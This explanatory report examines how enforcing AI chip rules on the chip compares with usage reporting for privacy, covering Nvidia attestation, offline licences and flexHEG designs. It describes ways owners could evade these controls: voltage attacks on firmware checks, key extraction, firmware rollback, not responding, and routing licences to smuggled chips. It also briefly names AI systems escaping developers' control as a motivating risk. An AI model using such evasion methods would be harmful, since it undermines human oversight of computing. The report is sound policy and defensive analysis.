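# Do audit features undo the privacy advantage of enforcing AI chip rules on the chip itself?

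## What is local enforcement, and why is it said to protect privacy?

Local enforcement is a proposed way of governing artificial intelligence (AI) through the chips that run it. Engineers build a rule into a chip or its firmware (the low-level code that operates the device), and the chip blocks or slows forbidden use without reporting that use to anyone. The main alternative is usage reporting, in which chip owners, or the cloud companies that rent chips out, tell an authority what the chips are doing. Advocates of local enforcement say it protects privacy because the chip can apply the rule without sending anyone information about its owner or its work.

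AI chips are specialised processors, often graphics processing units (GPUs), used in the data centres where companies train and run large AI models. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimates that they made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023, though a leading developer may use more than 100,000 of them to train a single system. A handful of companies dominate the supply. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds machines that TSMC needs.

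That concentration is one reason governments look to chips to regulate AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three more. Large training runs draw so much power that they are hard to hide, exporters can withhold chips from a buyer, and anyone with access to the right counters can measure how much arithmetic the chips do. The fears behind the rules include terrorists using a model to develop a pathogen, military rivalry, and AI systems escaping their developers' control. The EU's AI Act already places extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, though smugglers have found ways around the controls.

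### A cap on computation, step by step

Enforcing a rule on a chip requires a meter that measures what the chip does, a condition the measurement must satisfy, and a mechanism that throttles the chip when the condition isn't met.

A chip can, for example, enforce a cap on its total work without sending any message outside the data centre. A meter counts arithmetic operations, or clock cycles, which are easier to count and a fair proxy. A monotonic counter, whose value can rise but never fall, preserves the total when the owner switches the chip off. At intervals the chip compares this total with a limit in protected memory, and if the total is above the limit, the chip stops or slows sharply. In a RAND Corporation scheme that Ansari describes, a chip without authorisation drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance.

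Current chips have some of the parts that local enforcement would need. Nvidia's H100 counts its own operations and memory accesses, but the counters are meant for debugging and users can reset them. A meter used for governance would have to prevent such resets.

The cap is harder to enforce when it applies to a model instead of a chip, because someone has to add up the operations that many chips contributed to the model. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Together they reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 10²⁵ ÷ (10⁴ × 10¹⁵) = 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days. By then each chip has done only 10²¹ operations, and its meter reads the same whether that work went into one very large model or a thousand small ones.

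The best-known design for doing this without an outside accountant is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe a second, smaller "guarantee processor" that sits between the AI chip and everything outside it and can inspect the data and instructions that pass through. A secure enclosure surrounds both processors. If someone breaches it, the device wipes its secret keys and can also blow fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. To enforce the cap, each guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to every intermediate result, recording the computation that went into it. If three devices contribute X, Y and Z operations to a result, the next device adds them and blocks any step that would take the total above the limit L. The receipts travel between chips, and no regulator has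 to see them. Owners could also use the same hardware with no rule switched on, just to prove claims to others, such as that a model took fewer than L operations.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) cites the finding that enforcement mechanisms are still largely policy proposals rather than chip designs that someone could build. Ansari repeats an earlier estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years for enough of the world's chips to have the feature.

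### The reporting alternative

Usage reporting, by contrast, has already been law in the United States. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and required cloud companies to report when foreign customers trained large models, until a later order revoked it in January 2025. Cloud companies are well placed to report usage because they already keep most of the relevant records for billing: which accelerators a customer has rented and for how many hours, how the chips connect, and how much power they draw. These records can also help reveal what kind of work a customer is running. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, across ten model architectures, from signals such as power consumption and memory traffic. That result comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically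 tested the classifiers on customers who disguise their work.

More demanding versions track each chip throughout its life. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes registering every high-performance AI chip when it is made, with routine third-party audits of the sites that hold these chips. Automated checks would raise an alarm when a chip registered to one laboratory reports usage from another region, or when its hours of use exceed a project's declared needs.

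Reporting on this scale reveals a lot of information and may still be inaccurate. Ansari observes that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on companies' self-reported figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

### The privacy case and its authors

O'Gara and colleagues make a cautious version of the argument for local enforcement. They reason that if chips cannot run activities that break an agreed rule, there is less need for monitoring, and so less data for an agency to share or lose. They add that preventing violations is better than punishing them afterwards. They write only of "reducing" the need for monitoring, and they list local enforcement as one safeguard among several, alongside limiting controls to the highest-risk hardware and sharing data only with the owner's knowledge and consent.

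*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from August 2024, goes much further, claiming that local checking removes the need for "any centralised 'chip registries', geolocation capabilities or even human inspections". The concept goes back to the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad. In *flexHEG*, a recorded talk, he bases the argument on three standard properties in information security: confidentiality (nobody can read your data), integrity (nobody can alter it) and availability (nobody can stop you from computing). He argues that a governing authority should control only availability, and that the owner should be able to rely on the chip for confidentiality and integrity, whatever firmware updates arrive later. As a practical test, he proposes that every core function should work behind a data diode, a connection that lets data flow in but physically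 prevents it from flowing out.

Eight months after the memo, Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, judged key parts of this vision infeasible, at least for early versions. A chip cannot observe malicious intent, and many safety properties of advanced models are hard to define precisely enough to check automatically. Enforcing rules on these matters therefore requires someone to share some information with an authority. Complete trust in the rule checker, the update mechanism and the enclosure would also be unjustified until they had been widely used. Occasional physical inspections would therefore be necessary in practice, and inspectors would need a registry of owners and locations. This restored the registries and inspections that the memo had hoped to abolish. The narrower promise that remained was that the device should not depend on contacting an authority for its basic functions,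 and that the user should make any disclosure, freely or under legal compulsion.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made a narrower claim from the start. Its report *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) says that on-chip governance requires no "secret monitoring of users" and no back doors. It gives the example of the iPhone, whose chips already prevent the installation of unauthorised applications. But the only monitoring it rules out is secret monitoring. The report also calls for a way to track who owns data-centre AI chips and for some form of inspection where tampering is a concern, which are both consistent with its claim if done openly.

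*Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, a later essay for the Institute for Progress, another US think tank, returns to stronger language. It sets the goal of eliminating any need to send sensitive data to third parties, and compares the hardware to an odometer, which let sellers of used cars prove how far a car had gone. The comparison is apt, but it supports limited disclosure rather than no disclosure. An odometer protects privacy because it shows the buyer how far the car has gone without showing where.

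### Whose privacy, and which facts?

"Privacy" covers at least three interests here, and they can conflict. Few individuals own a data-centre chip, so the risk to them is mostly indirect. A government could gain a view into much of the country's computing, and perhaps the ability to turn it off. O'Gara and colleagues take this risk seriously and cite the Clipper chip, a US encryption device of the 1990s that had a back door for government agencies and was never widely used. But they doubt that on-chip enforcement would add much to the tools authoritarian governments already have, such as facial recognition and internet censorship.

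Companies want to protect trade secrets, including model weights (the numbers that training produces), data and methods. O'Gara and colleagues point out that leaks could speed up competitors, and that even the fear of leaks might push developers to hurry. The computing capabilities of governments and armed forces are sensitive and a target for espionage, and whether a cluster exists at a certain site may itself be secret. A defence ministry could not accept a location check that would do little harm to a company that publishes the address of its new data centre.

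It helps, then, to ask of any design which facts leave the chip. There are five kinds of disclosure.

| Kind | What an outsider learns | How usage reporting can disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which chip, or whose | Customer checks by cloud companies; a chip registry |
| Location | Where the chip is | A registry entry that names the site |
| Time | When it was running | Dated usage records |
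| Amount | How much computing it did | Chip-hours; the operations behind a model |
| Content | What computation it did | A classifier's verdict that a job was AI training; the data set used |

Full usage reporting can disclose all five, while pure local enforcement in theory discloses none. Facts that look harmless separately may be revealing in combination. For example, several weeks of data on the amount and time of use would show a competitor when a rival began a large training run and roughly how large it was. The risk also depends on who receives the data, because it can leak from each additional holder, and the data a monitoring agency holds makes it a target.

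### Keys, updates and clocks

Even pure local enforcement can disclose some information. A chip has to distinguish a genuine rule from a forged one, so it stores the rule-setter's public key in memory that the owner cannot change. When many chips share an accounting task, each also needs a device identity key, a secret key unique to that chip, to prove its identity to the others. O'Gara and colleagues would place the public halves of such keys in a registry so that a verifier can match a chip's signature to an ownership record, and such a registry discloses identity before the chip has done any work.

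Rules also change, so chips need updates. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor might have to install new firmware every three months or so, and block the chip if it doesn't. Davidad would like new rules to arrive as often as every ten minutes, so that authorities could respond to an emergency. How updates are delivered affects privacy, because a broadcast reaches every chip and reveals nothing about who received it, while a download gives the server at least a network address and a time.

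A greater risk is that whoever can update the rule could add a requirement to report. Davidad's remedy is to allow updates that irreversibly narrow what later updates may do. Petrie and colleagues think this is most likely infeasible for early versions, because someone would have to define "phoning home" and "backdoor" precisely enough for firmware to apply the definitions, and get that firmware right before the chip ships.

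Enforcing deadlines, including the deadline for the next update, requires a trusted clock. An owner might try to slow the clock by changing the temperature or interfering with the power supply, so in the 2024 memo's design, tamper sensors protect the clock and the whole system has its own power source. The clock discloses no information, but it is another part that an owner can attack.

### The trouble with silence

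If a chip reports nothing, outsiders can't tell whether its rule still works or its owner has defeated it. The owner has the strongest motive to defeat the rule and also has physical access to the chip. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a common attack in which the attacker replaces the firmware, then disturbs the voltage at the exact moment when the chip checks the firmware's signature, so that the check wrongly passes. Better chips resist this attack, but it is hard to be confident that they are secure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns of major, inherent difficulties in securing high-performance chips, and notes that a flaw in the security features could mean replacing millions of them.

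A chip's protection against its owner can be tamper-proof or tamper-evident. O'Gara and colleagues define tamper-proof protection as making tampering impossible for any relevant attacker, given that attacker's abilities and budget. They define tamper-evident protection as leaving traces of interference that an inspector can find quickly and cheaply, without preventing the interference. A chip that enforces rules without reporting to anyone or being inspected has to be nearly tamper-proof. Ansari considers that unrealistic against states and recommends tamper-evidence, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections. Petrie and Aarne agree that tamper-evidence is enough to prove what a chip has done, but to guarantee how it will be used, they want an enclosure that disables the chip when someone breaks in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*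 (2025) adds that tamper-evident chips help identify violators but need some separate form of enforcement. They also need an inspector, who has to know where the chips are.

Some proposals therefore add an audit feature, meaning anything that lets an outsider check that local enforcement still works. Local enforcement combined with an audit feature is a hybrid. A hybrid may deter an owner who would cheat only in secret, but it will not deter one who doesn't mind being caught. Three audit features are the most common in these proposals.

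With periodic attestation, a chip regularly signs a statement about its identity, firmware and settings, and a remote verifier, which may be a regulator, the chip maker or a third party, checks it. These statements usually come from a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the chip. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that this environment lets an outsider get verifiable information from the chip itself rather than from its operator.

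An offline licence is a signed, expiring permission that the chip checks without a network connection. To keep the chip running at full speed, the owner must get a new licence from the authorizer, which signs licences and can refuse to renew them.

A device log is a record kept on or beside the chip. An authorized person reads it later, perhaps during an inspection, and until then it does not have to leave the building.

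Some proposals make disclosure a condition of use. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments require new AI chips to attest securely to their location in order to function. Under such a rule, a chip would not work if its owner kept its location private.

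## What does periodic attestation tell an outsider about a chip?

Periodic attestation shows an outsider which chip responded, when it responded and what firmware it was running, but not what work it was doing. No regulator currently checks local enforcement this way, but Nvidia's data-centre GPUs already use attestation for a commercial purpose, confidential computing. A governance scheme would probably follow similar steps.

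Confidential computing is for customers who rent a GPU from a cloud company and don't want that company to read their data. The customer's program runs in a protected virtual machine, a part of the server that the cloud company cannot look into, and data travels encrypted between this machine and the GPU. Before sending sensitive data, the customer wants evidence that the GPU is genuine and its firmware is unaltered. A regulator would want the same evidence, and in both cases the party under suspicion has physical possession of the chip.

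Nvidia has published only part of the design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues worked out much of the rest by intercepting messages between an H100 and its software (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2026). The attestation procedure is the same for a single chip of the newer Blackwell generation, according to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*.

### One attestation, step by step

The procedure begins in the factory, where Nvidia burns a device identity key into each GPU. Only a security processor inside the GPU can read this key. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed document that ties the matching public key to that one device.

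Each time the GPU starts, it checks Nvidia's signature on its firmware before running it. It also measures the firmware by computing hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters even one bit of the original. The GPU mixes its fused secret with some of these measurements to derive a second key, the attestation key, so altered firmware should produce a different key. It then signs a certificate for the attestation key with the device identity key.

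To start a check, the verifier sends a nonce, a value used only once. The GPU includes the nonce in its report and signs the whole report with the attestation key (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, *ENCLAVEX*, 2026). An owner who alters the firmware therefore cannot pass a later check by resending a report saved before the change.

The verifier confirms that the attestation key belongs to a real Nvidia GPU by following a chain of five certificates. The attestation certificate and the device identity certificate come from the GPU. The other three, for the provisioner, the model and the root, come from Nvidia's driver software on the server. Someone who controls the server might have tampered with the driver, so the verifier replaces the root certificate with its own trusted copy. It also uses an online Nvidia service to check whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.

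If the chain is sound, the verifier checks the signature on the report and reads its contents. An H100 report contains the version numbers of the driver and the VBIOS (the firmware that starts the GPU) and 64 measurement records, each with a hash of one component. The verifier uses the version numbers to download the matching reference values from Nvidia, checks Nvidia's signature on them, and compares them with the measurements. A single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

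### What the report contains

Nvidia's *Introduction* to its reference-value service lists what the measurements cover: the hardware configuration, the firmware, the state of the hardware at start-up, settings that can change while the GPU runs, small programs that the driver loads onto the GPU, and some proprietary signed data. After the comparison, the verifier produces a list of results, called claims. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists every field, including a unique device identifier, the model, the driver and VBIOS versions, whether secure boot is on, and whether debugging is enabled. An optional field identifies the GPU's links to the switches that join it to other GPUs, which gives some indication of how the owner has wired the server.

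No field holds model weights, training data, the user's program, a count of operations or the address of the building. The hashes do not reveal this information indirectly either, because they are computed from Nvidia's firmware and the chip's settings, not the customer's files.

| Kind of disclosure | What one attestation discloses |
|---|---|
| Identity | The exact chip, through its certificate and unique identifier |
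| Location | Nothing in the report, but an online check exposes a network address |
| Time | That the chip was on at the moment of the check |
| Amount | Nothing |
| Content | Nothing about the workload; the driver version and perhaps the wiring |

One attestation discloses much less than usage reporting. The chip's location is the least certain thing an outsider can learn from it, because a network address may point to a particular data centre or only to a company's head office. Proposed location checks use separate signals to locate a chip more reliably.

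### What a series of checks adds

A device certificate is unique and stays the same for the life of the chip. Anyone who receives two reports with the same certificate knows they came from the same GPU, even if months have passed and the chip has a new owner. Linked in this way, the reports disclose facts that no single report contains.

Suppose an outsider receives one attestation a day from every working GPU at a company and can see which account sent it. Over nine months, the records might look like this.

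| Month | Certificates that answer | What the outsider can infer |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1,000 | The company has at least 1,000 GPUs |
| March | 1,600, of which 600 are new | The fleet has grown by 60 per cent |
| June | 400 for three weeks, then 1,600 again | The company switched off or disconnected most of the fleet |
| September | 1,400, while the other 200 answer from another firm's account | The company sold or lent 200 GPUs |

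The records also let an outsider calculate the maximum amount of computing the chips could have done. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, 1,600 of them can perform at most 1.6 × 10¹⁸. They would need at least 10²⁵ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 6.3 million seconds, or about 72 days, to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A competitor could use the same calculation to estimate the earliest date for a rival's next model.

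How much the timing of checks reveals depends on what prompts them. If they follow a fixed daily schedule, a GPU that is switched on but idle looks the same as one at full load, so the outsider can detect idle periods only when the owner cuts the power or the connection. In Nvidia's confidential mode, however, programs can run on the GPU only after a successful attestation (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). If the verifier is outside the owner's company, a thousand checks within ten minutes would suggest that a large job was about to start.

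Linkability also has a security purpose. If all certificates were interchangeable, the outsider could count 1,600 valid answers, but they might all come from one unaltered chip answering for 1,599 altered ones. Nvidia also couldn't revoke a single compromised device. Anonymous attestation schemes try to keep some of these protections while hiding which chip answered.

### Who receives the information?

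An owner can run the verifier itself using Nvidia's software, but in the standard set-up the software still contacts Nvidia, so this doesn't avoid all the disclosure. Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a program that collects and checks the evidence on the owner's machine but uses Nvidia's cloud services for reference values and revocation. Nvidia's *Integration Options* is less consistent, since it rates the network dependency of local attestation as "medium" but also advertises "zero network dependencies after setup". Gu and colleagues observed the H100's verifier sending several requests to the revocation service, which fits the description in *Attestation using Local Verifier*.

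A request for reference values needs to name only a driver version, as an example in Nvidia's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* shows, and thousands of GPUs may share that version. A revocation request, however, has to identify a certificate. In a sample from Nvidia's *API Documentation*, the request includes the certificate's serial number and the response records the time. When the certificate belongs to a device, Nvidia learns which GPU someone is checking, and when.

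Nvidia can also connect the request to a customer. It gave advance notice that from 15 August 2025 users of its attestation services would need a key tied to an account, and that requests without one would get much slower service. Its current terms for confidential computing (Nvidia, 2026) allow it to collect IP addresses and the certificates that uniquely identify a customer's GPU, to provide the service and for security and troubleshooting. Nvidia promises to delete the data when it no longer needs them for those purposes, but gives no fixed period. Commercial customers must keep records of their use of the software for at least three years after the subscription ends, and Nvidia or an independent auditor may inspect those records.

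Owners can reduce this contact. Nvidia's *OCSP Client* documentation describes a way to store revocation answers for a set time, although the sample answer in the API documentation is valid for only one day. For sites with no internet connection, Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, which keeps a copy of the reference values and revocation data on the owner's premises. This requires an agreement with Nvidia, and if the copy has to be refreshed one certificate at a time, Nvidia will still learn which chips the site holds. If every verifier instead downloaded a complete list of revoked certificates, it could check for revocations without singling out any chip.

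A more basic problem is that owner-run verification gives outsiders no assurance, because an owner who has defeated the rule can also edit the verifier's verdict. For governance, someone other than the owner must therefore receive the signed report, or at least a verdict from a verifier the owner doesn't control.

#### The chip maker as verifier

Nvidia already offers to be that verifier. Its Remote Attestation Service receives the evidence, compares it with the reference values and returns a signed result. Nvidia labels this arrangement its "most secure". Because Nvidia also sells the chips and supplies the reference values, using its service doesn't send the evidence to a company that wasn't already involved. But it gives one company information about many competing owners, and an owner outside the United States might worry that US authorities could obtain the records.

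Nvidia's free monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, comes close to the periodic attestation described in the governance proposals. It launched in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). Nvidia says a program on the owner's servers collects signed measurements from each GPU and sends them to the Remote Attestation Service. The attestation feature works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation. It runs every 24 hours by default and can also run on demand. The interval can be as short as five minutes, according to Nvidia's *Configuration* page. At that rate Nvidia would receive 288 reports a day from each chip, a nearly continuous record of when it was on.

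By default, the same program also exports health data every minute. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the server's public IP address, each GPU's serial number, the time of the last start-up, clock speeds and the amount of memory in use. The service keeps data for 365 days unless the customer changes the setting, according to Nvidia's *Settings* page. Together, the data cover identity, time and much of what an outsider would need to estimate the amount of computing, so in practice the program resembles usage reporting with an integrity check.

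Owners have good reason to accept the service, since its data help them find overheating or failing chips. They can also read the program's source code, switch off attestation, or leave the service with a single command listed on Nvidia's *Usage* page. The service protects privacy by letting owners refuse. A regulator could not rely on the service without taking that freedom away, and would then have to decide whether to make the telemetry compulsory too.

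#### A third party or the state

With today's services, using an independent verifier to keep the information from both the chip maker and the government usually adds a recipient without removing one. Intel's commercial service, Intel Trust Authority, can verify Nvidia GPUs, but it ordinarily forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia. It can also check the evidence locally, but it still depends on Nvidia for reference values and revocation answers.

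A government that ran its own verifier would also learn the size and growth of every fleet under its authority, but it would still need Nvidia to supply the values that define good firmware. It could learn less by accepting Nvidia's verdicts instead of the full reports. Nvidia's claims format keeps the overall pass or fail result separate from the detailed claims, so in principle an owner could forward the verdict and nonce without the chip's identifier. The government would then see little more than a series of passes, and would have to trust Nvidia that each came from a different chip.

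### Checking the firmware or checking the work

Integrity attestation covers the chip's firmware and settings, while workload attestation covers the program the chip is running and discloses much more. The two are easy to confuse because they use the same cryptography.

In EnclaveX, the system that Schambach and colleagues built, the protected virtual machine and the GPU must first pass integrity checks. A component of the machine's operating system then computes a hash of the running AI application, signs it and sends it to a verification service. The service compares the hash with a policy written by the user, and releases the keys to the user's encrypted data only if they match. This discloses little in the intended setting, because the user already knows which program should be running.

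The same hash would reveal information about a company's programs if it went to a regulator. The regulator could see when a company ran the same program again, or whether two companies were running identical code. It could also hash publicly available programs and look for matches. But it could not tell from the hash of an unfamiliar private program whether the program was allowed. To find out, the regulator would have to inspect the code or trust someone who had, and even the code might not show how large a model the company trained with it.

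Performance overhead would do little to discourage a regulator from asking for workload attestation. In tests with a small language model on an H200 GPU, Schambach and colleagues measured throughput overheads of 35 to 63 per cent from confidential mode, depending on how many requests the GPU handled at once. Adding their application-level protection caused no measurable further slowdown. Once a data centre has accepted the slowdown from confidential mode, the main objection to workload attestation is what it discloses.

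Some claims about a workload disclose less than a hash of the program. The signed receipts in the flexHEG design, for example, would include the number of operations behind a result but not the code. But activity data can reveal content. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that Nvidia disables the GPU's performance counters in full confidential mode because someone could use them to infer what the chip is doing. A governance meter would need similar counts, so its designers would have to keep the detailed readings inside the chip.

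If outsiders know what rule a chip's firmware applies, and attestation shows that the firmware is intact, they can conclude without seeing the program that the rule applies to whatever the chip runs. This gives local enforcement an advantage over schemes that examine the work itself. The reasoning holds only for rules that the firmware can apply without outside help, such as a cap on operations, and not for rules about a model's purpose.

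### What attestation catches and what it misses

Attestation can reveal altered firmware that gets past the signature check, for instance through the voltage attack that Petrie and Aarne describe. The altered firmware will still have a different hash, and the verifier will find the mismatch as long as the code that takes the measurements is intact. The claims also reveal some simpler changes, such as turning off secure boot.

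Outdated firmware is harder to catch because it carries a genuine signature. An owner might reinstall an old version because it has a known flaw. The verifier downloads the reference values for whichever version the report names, so the old firmware can match them. To catch it, the verifier must also require a minimum version, or Nvidia must revoke the certificate for the old values.

Even a current version may have unfixed flaws. Gu and colleagues found that an H100 in confidential mode encrypted the contents of the driver's commands but left most of the metadata readable. Someone controlling the server could follow the pattern of commands, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some of them. Attestation cannot expose such a flaw because the reference values reflect the same flawed design, and enforcement firmware with a loophole would pass for the same reason.

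Attestation has a more serious gap if someone extracts a chip's key. Whoever holds the key can sign any nonce together with the measurements the verifier expects, and the result will look like a report from an untouched chip. Nvidia can revoke the certificate, but only after someone notices the theft. Linkable checks help detect it, since responses from the same identity in two places at once suggest that the key has been copied.

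Nvidia does not claim that its design stops the most sophisticated physical attacks. Gu and colleagues note that opening the chip's package to probe its internal connections is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That is fairly reassuring for a cloud customer, because the cloud company has little reason to ruin an expensive GPU to read one customer's data. It is less reassuring for a regulator, because a government that owned thousands of GPUs could afford to ruin many of them in search of one usable key.

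An owner who can load altered firmware might use it between checks and restart the chip with the approved version before the next one. Frequent checks at unpredictable times leave less time for this, but they also give the verifier a more detailed record of when each chip is on.

The simplest way to evade attestation is not to respond. Nvidia's design does not try to prevent this, because whoever controls the server can always cut off the GPU. When a chip stops responding, the verifier cannot tell whether the owner has sold it, unplugged it or tampered with it, and the chip can keep working.

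## What does renewing a time-limited licence tell the licensing authority?

A chip that never answers an attestation request can keep working, but one that needs an offline licence stops or slows down when the licence runs out, so its owner can't avoid the authorizer by staying silent. Depending on the design, renewals can give the authorizer anything from a dated record of every chip to no information.

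Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip's owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block any "stop" signal. Refusing to renew the chip's licence is therefore the only reliable way to switch it off remotely.

The chip can check its licence without a live connection, but the authorizer may still receive information when the owner renews the licence. For example, the networking company Cisco lets customers with isolated equipment renew licences by copying text by hand between the product and Cisco's website, and Cisco still tracks the licences.

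### Licences, meters and throttles

A licence is a small signed file that sets how much work a chip may do. The chip's meter counts down this allowance. When the allowance runs out, a throttle slows or stops the chip until the owner loads another licence.

Intel already sells something similar. Its On Demand service uses licences to unlock extra functions on processors that customers have already installed.

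O'Gara and colleagues note that the throttle could restrict one capability, such as memory transfers, and leave the others alone. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* argues that a complete shutdown is too drastic for many threats and disrupts other work on the same system.

O'Gara and colleagues list several quantities that a chip could count, and the choice affects privacy because some reveal more about the work than others. The meter's readings can stay on the chip, but a request for a new allowance still shows that the last one has run out. Clock cycles and energy show little more than how long and how hard a chip has been running. Traffic between chips is a sign of training or running a model across many of them. If a licence limited that traffic, an owner who needed a new licence early would reveal that its chips had been working closely together.

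### A licence for one named chip

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) contains the most detailed plan for existing chips. Petrie estimates that a chip maker could implement it through a firmware update within a year, if the chips already verify their firmware, block a return to older versions and have some secure permanent memory. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 meets these conditions.

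Each licence contains an allowance of clock cycles, the device ID of one chip and a licence number. The device ID stops an owner from using the licence on other chips. To prevent reuse on the same chip, the chip stores the highest licence number it has accepted and rejects any licence whose number is not higher. In Petrie's example the allowance is 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in nearly seven days.

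To get licences, an owner sends the regulator a list of device IDs. Petrie says an email would be enough, even for chips with no connection to the outside world. Each request tells the regulator which devices the owner wants licensed and when the owner asked.

The number of licences also shows roughly how much the chip is used. If the regulator issues 40 of these licences for a chip in a year, it knows that they cover at most 40 × 6.8 = 272 days of running. The chip may have run for less, because in this design it loses any unused cycles when the owner switches it off. The clock also ticks whether the chip is busy or idle, so the figure is closer to a measure of time switched on than of work done.

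An owner might stockpile licences in case the regulator later stopped issuing them. To prevent this, Petrie suggests that regulators could demand an attestation that the chip has used its earlier licences before they issue more. That would improve the regulator's control, but it would also give the regulator a fairly good estimate of each chip's running time instead of a loose upper limit, along with everything else that an attestation discloses.

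Chip makers may also receive this information. Petrie would keep licensing decisions away from them, because they might approve too much to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal. But he suggests that they could distribute the signed licences from their existing servers, which would let them see which chips were receiving licences and when.

These disclosures let the regulator refuse to renew a particular chip's licence. A stolen chip soon stops working because the thief has no approved account through which to renew its licence. If inspectors find chips missing from a data centre, the regulator can stop licensing those chips without affecting the others.

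Renewal is much less useful for detecting a problem in the first place. An owner who has secretly shipped a chip abroad can keep applying for its licences and forward them to the chip's location. An owner who has disabled the meter can also keep applying to avoid suspicion. If renewals for a chip stop, inspectors can investigate, but the chip may only be broken or in storage.

Petrie accepts that the firmware version is vulnerable to physical attack, though he expects such attacks to require expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. He also describes a fallback for chips without secure memory. Each time such a chip starts, it generates a request containing random data, which the owner sends to the regulator to sign. The chip no longer has to keep a record of old licences, but the regulator learns of every restart.

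### Thousands of random numbers

Petrie (2025) builds a stronger design on that exchange in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. He would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each new chip. Each block would control a simple but essential function, such as routing data left or right. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control. The blocks would take up little space. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use 4 × 10⁸ transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

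When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero. Each block generates a random 128-bit nonce, and the owner forwards the nonces to the authorizer. The authorizer signs and returns a licence for each nonce. Each block checks its licence against a public key built into the circuit and adds the permitted amount to its allowance. It then subtracts one for every operation it lets through. When the allowance reaches zero, the block disables its function again.

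An old licence is useless because it matches only the nonce the authorizer signed it for. Petrie estimates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new nonce repeats an approved one is about 10⁻²⁵.

The main version of the block stores no secret and its nonces are random, so the authorizer can't tell which chip produced a nonce, or whether two nonces from different days came from the same chip. The authorizer does know who sent the request, since it has to decide whether that owner should get a licence. If it also knows how many blocks each chip has, it can divide the number of nonces by that figure to find how many chips' worth of licences the owner wants.

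A chip has no allowance when it powers on, so the authorizer can detect restarts from licence requests. Suppose a company normally renews twice a day, and one night it sends a full set of nonces for 1,000 chips between its usual renewals. The authorizer can infer that the site probably lost power, or that the company has just switched on a large cluster. Frequent renewals may also reveal how much the chips are being used, since a busy chip uses up an allowance of operations sooner than an idle one.

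Petrie's advice on security would remove much of this anonymity. He recommends putting several kinds of block on each chip, so that a flaw in one kind does not unlock the whole chip. One alternative replaces the random number with a block ID and a counter. Another gives each block a secret key that the authorizer also holds, so the authorizer has to know which block it is authorizing. A single block of either kind would be enough to identify the chip, even if all the other blocks were anonymous.

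The nonces also total about 10 kilobytes of output, and Petrie acknowledges that operators of isolated data centres may worry that this output could carry other information.

### What anonymity costs

An authorizer that can't tell chips apart can't refuse to license a stolen one. Suppose a company lawfully owns 1,000 chips, and a smuggler holds 200 stolen ones in a country where they are banned. The smuggler sends the nonces from those 200 chips to a friendly employee, who adds them to the company's next request. The authorizer receives a longer list of random numbers and signs them all, and the employee sends the extra licences back to the smuggler. Even if the police give the authorizer the serial numbers of the stolen chips, it has nothing to compare them with, so it can only cut off the whole company.

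The obvious fix is to cap the number of requests each owner may make. One renewal covers all the blocks on a chip, so if every chip renews twice a day, the company needs 2,000 renewals a day, plus a margin for restarts. The table shows how many smuggled chips could use the rest of that margin if restarts take up 40 renewals on an ordinary day.

| Daily cap | Purpose of the margin | Renewals left on an ordinary day | Smuggled chips they could keep running |
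|---|---|---|---|
| 2,040 | Ordinary restarts only | 0 | 0 |
| 2,200 | A bad day | 160 | 80 |
| 3,000 | A power cut across the whole site | 960 | 480 |

A tight cap leaves no room for smuggled chips, but it could keep a lawful data centre shut after a power cut. The authorizer could grant exceptions, but then the owner would have to explain each outage.

Even a cap with no margin doesn't stop substitution. The company could switch off 200 of its older chips and give their renewals to the smuggler's 200. It could also ship 200 of its own chips to the banned country and keep sending their nonces. In both cases the total stays the same, so the authorizer has no reason to object.

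A cap on requests can therefore enforce a limit on an owner's total computing, but not a rule about which chips may run or where. It also reduces owners' privacy, because the authorizer has to know how many chips each owner has and hear about every sale.

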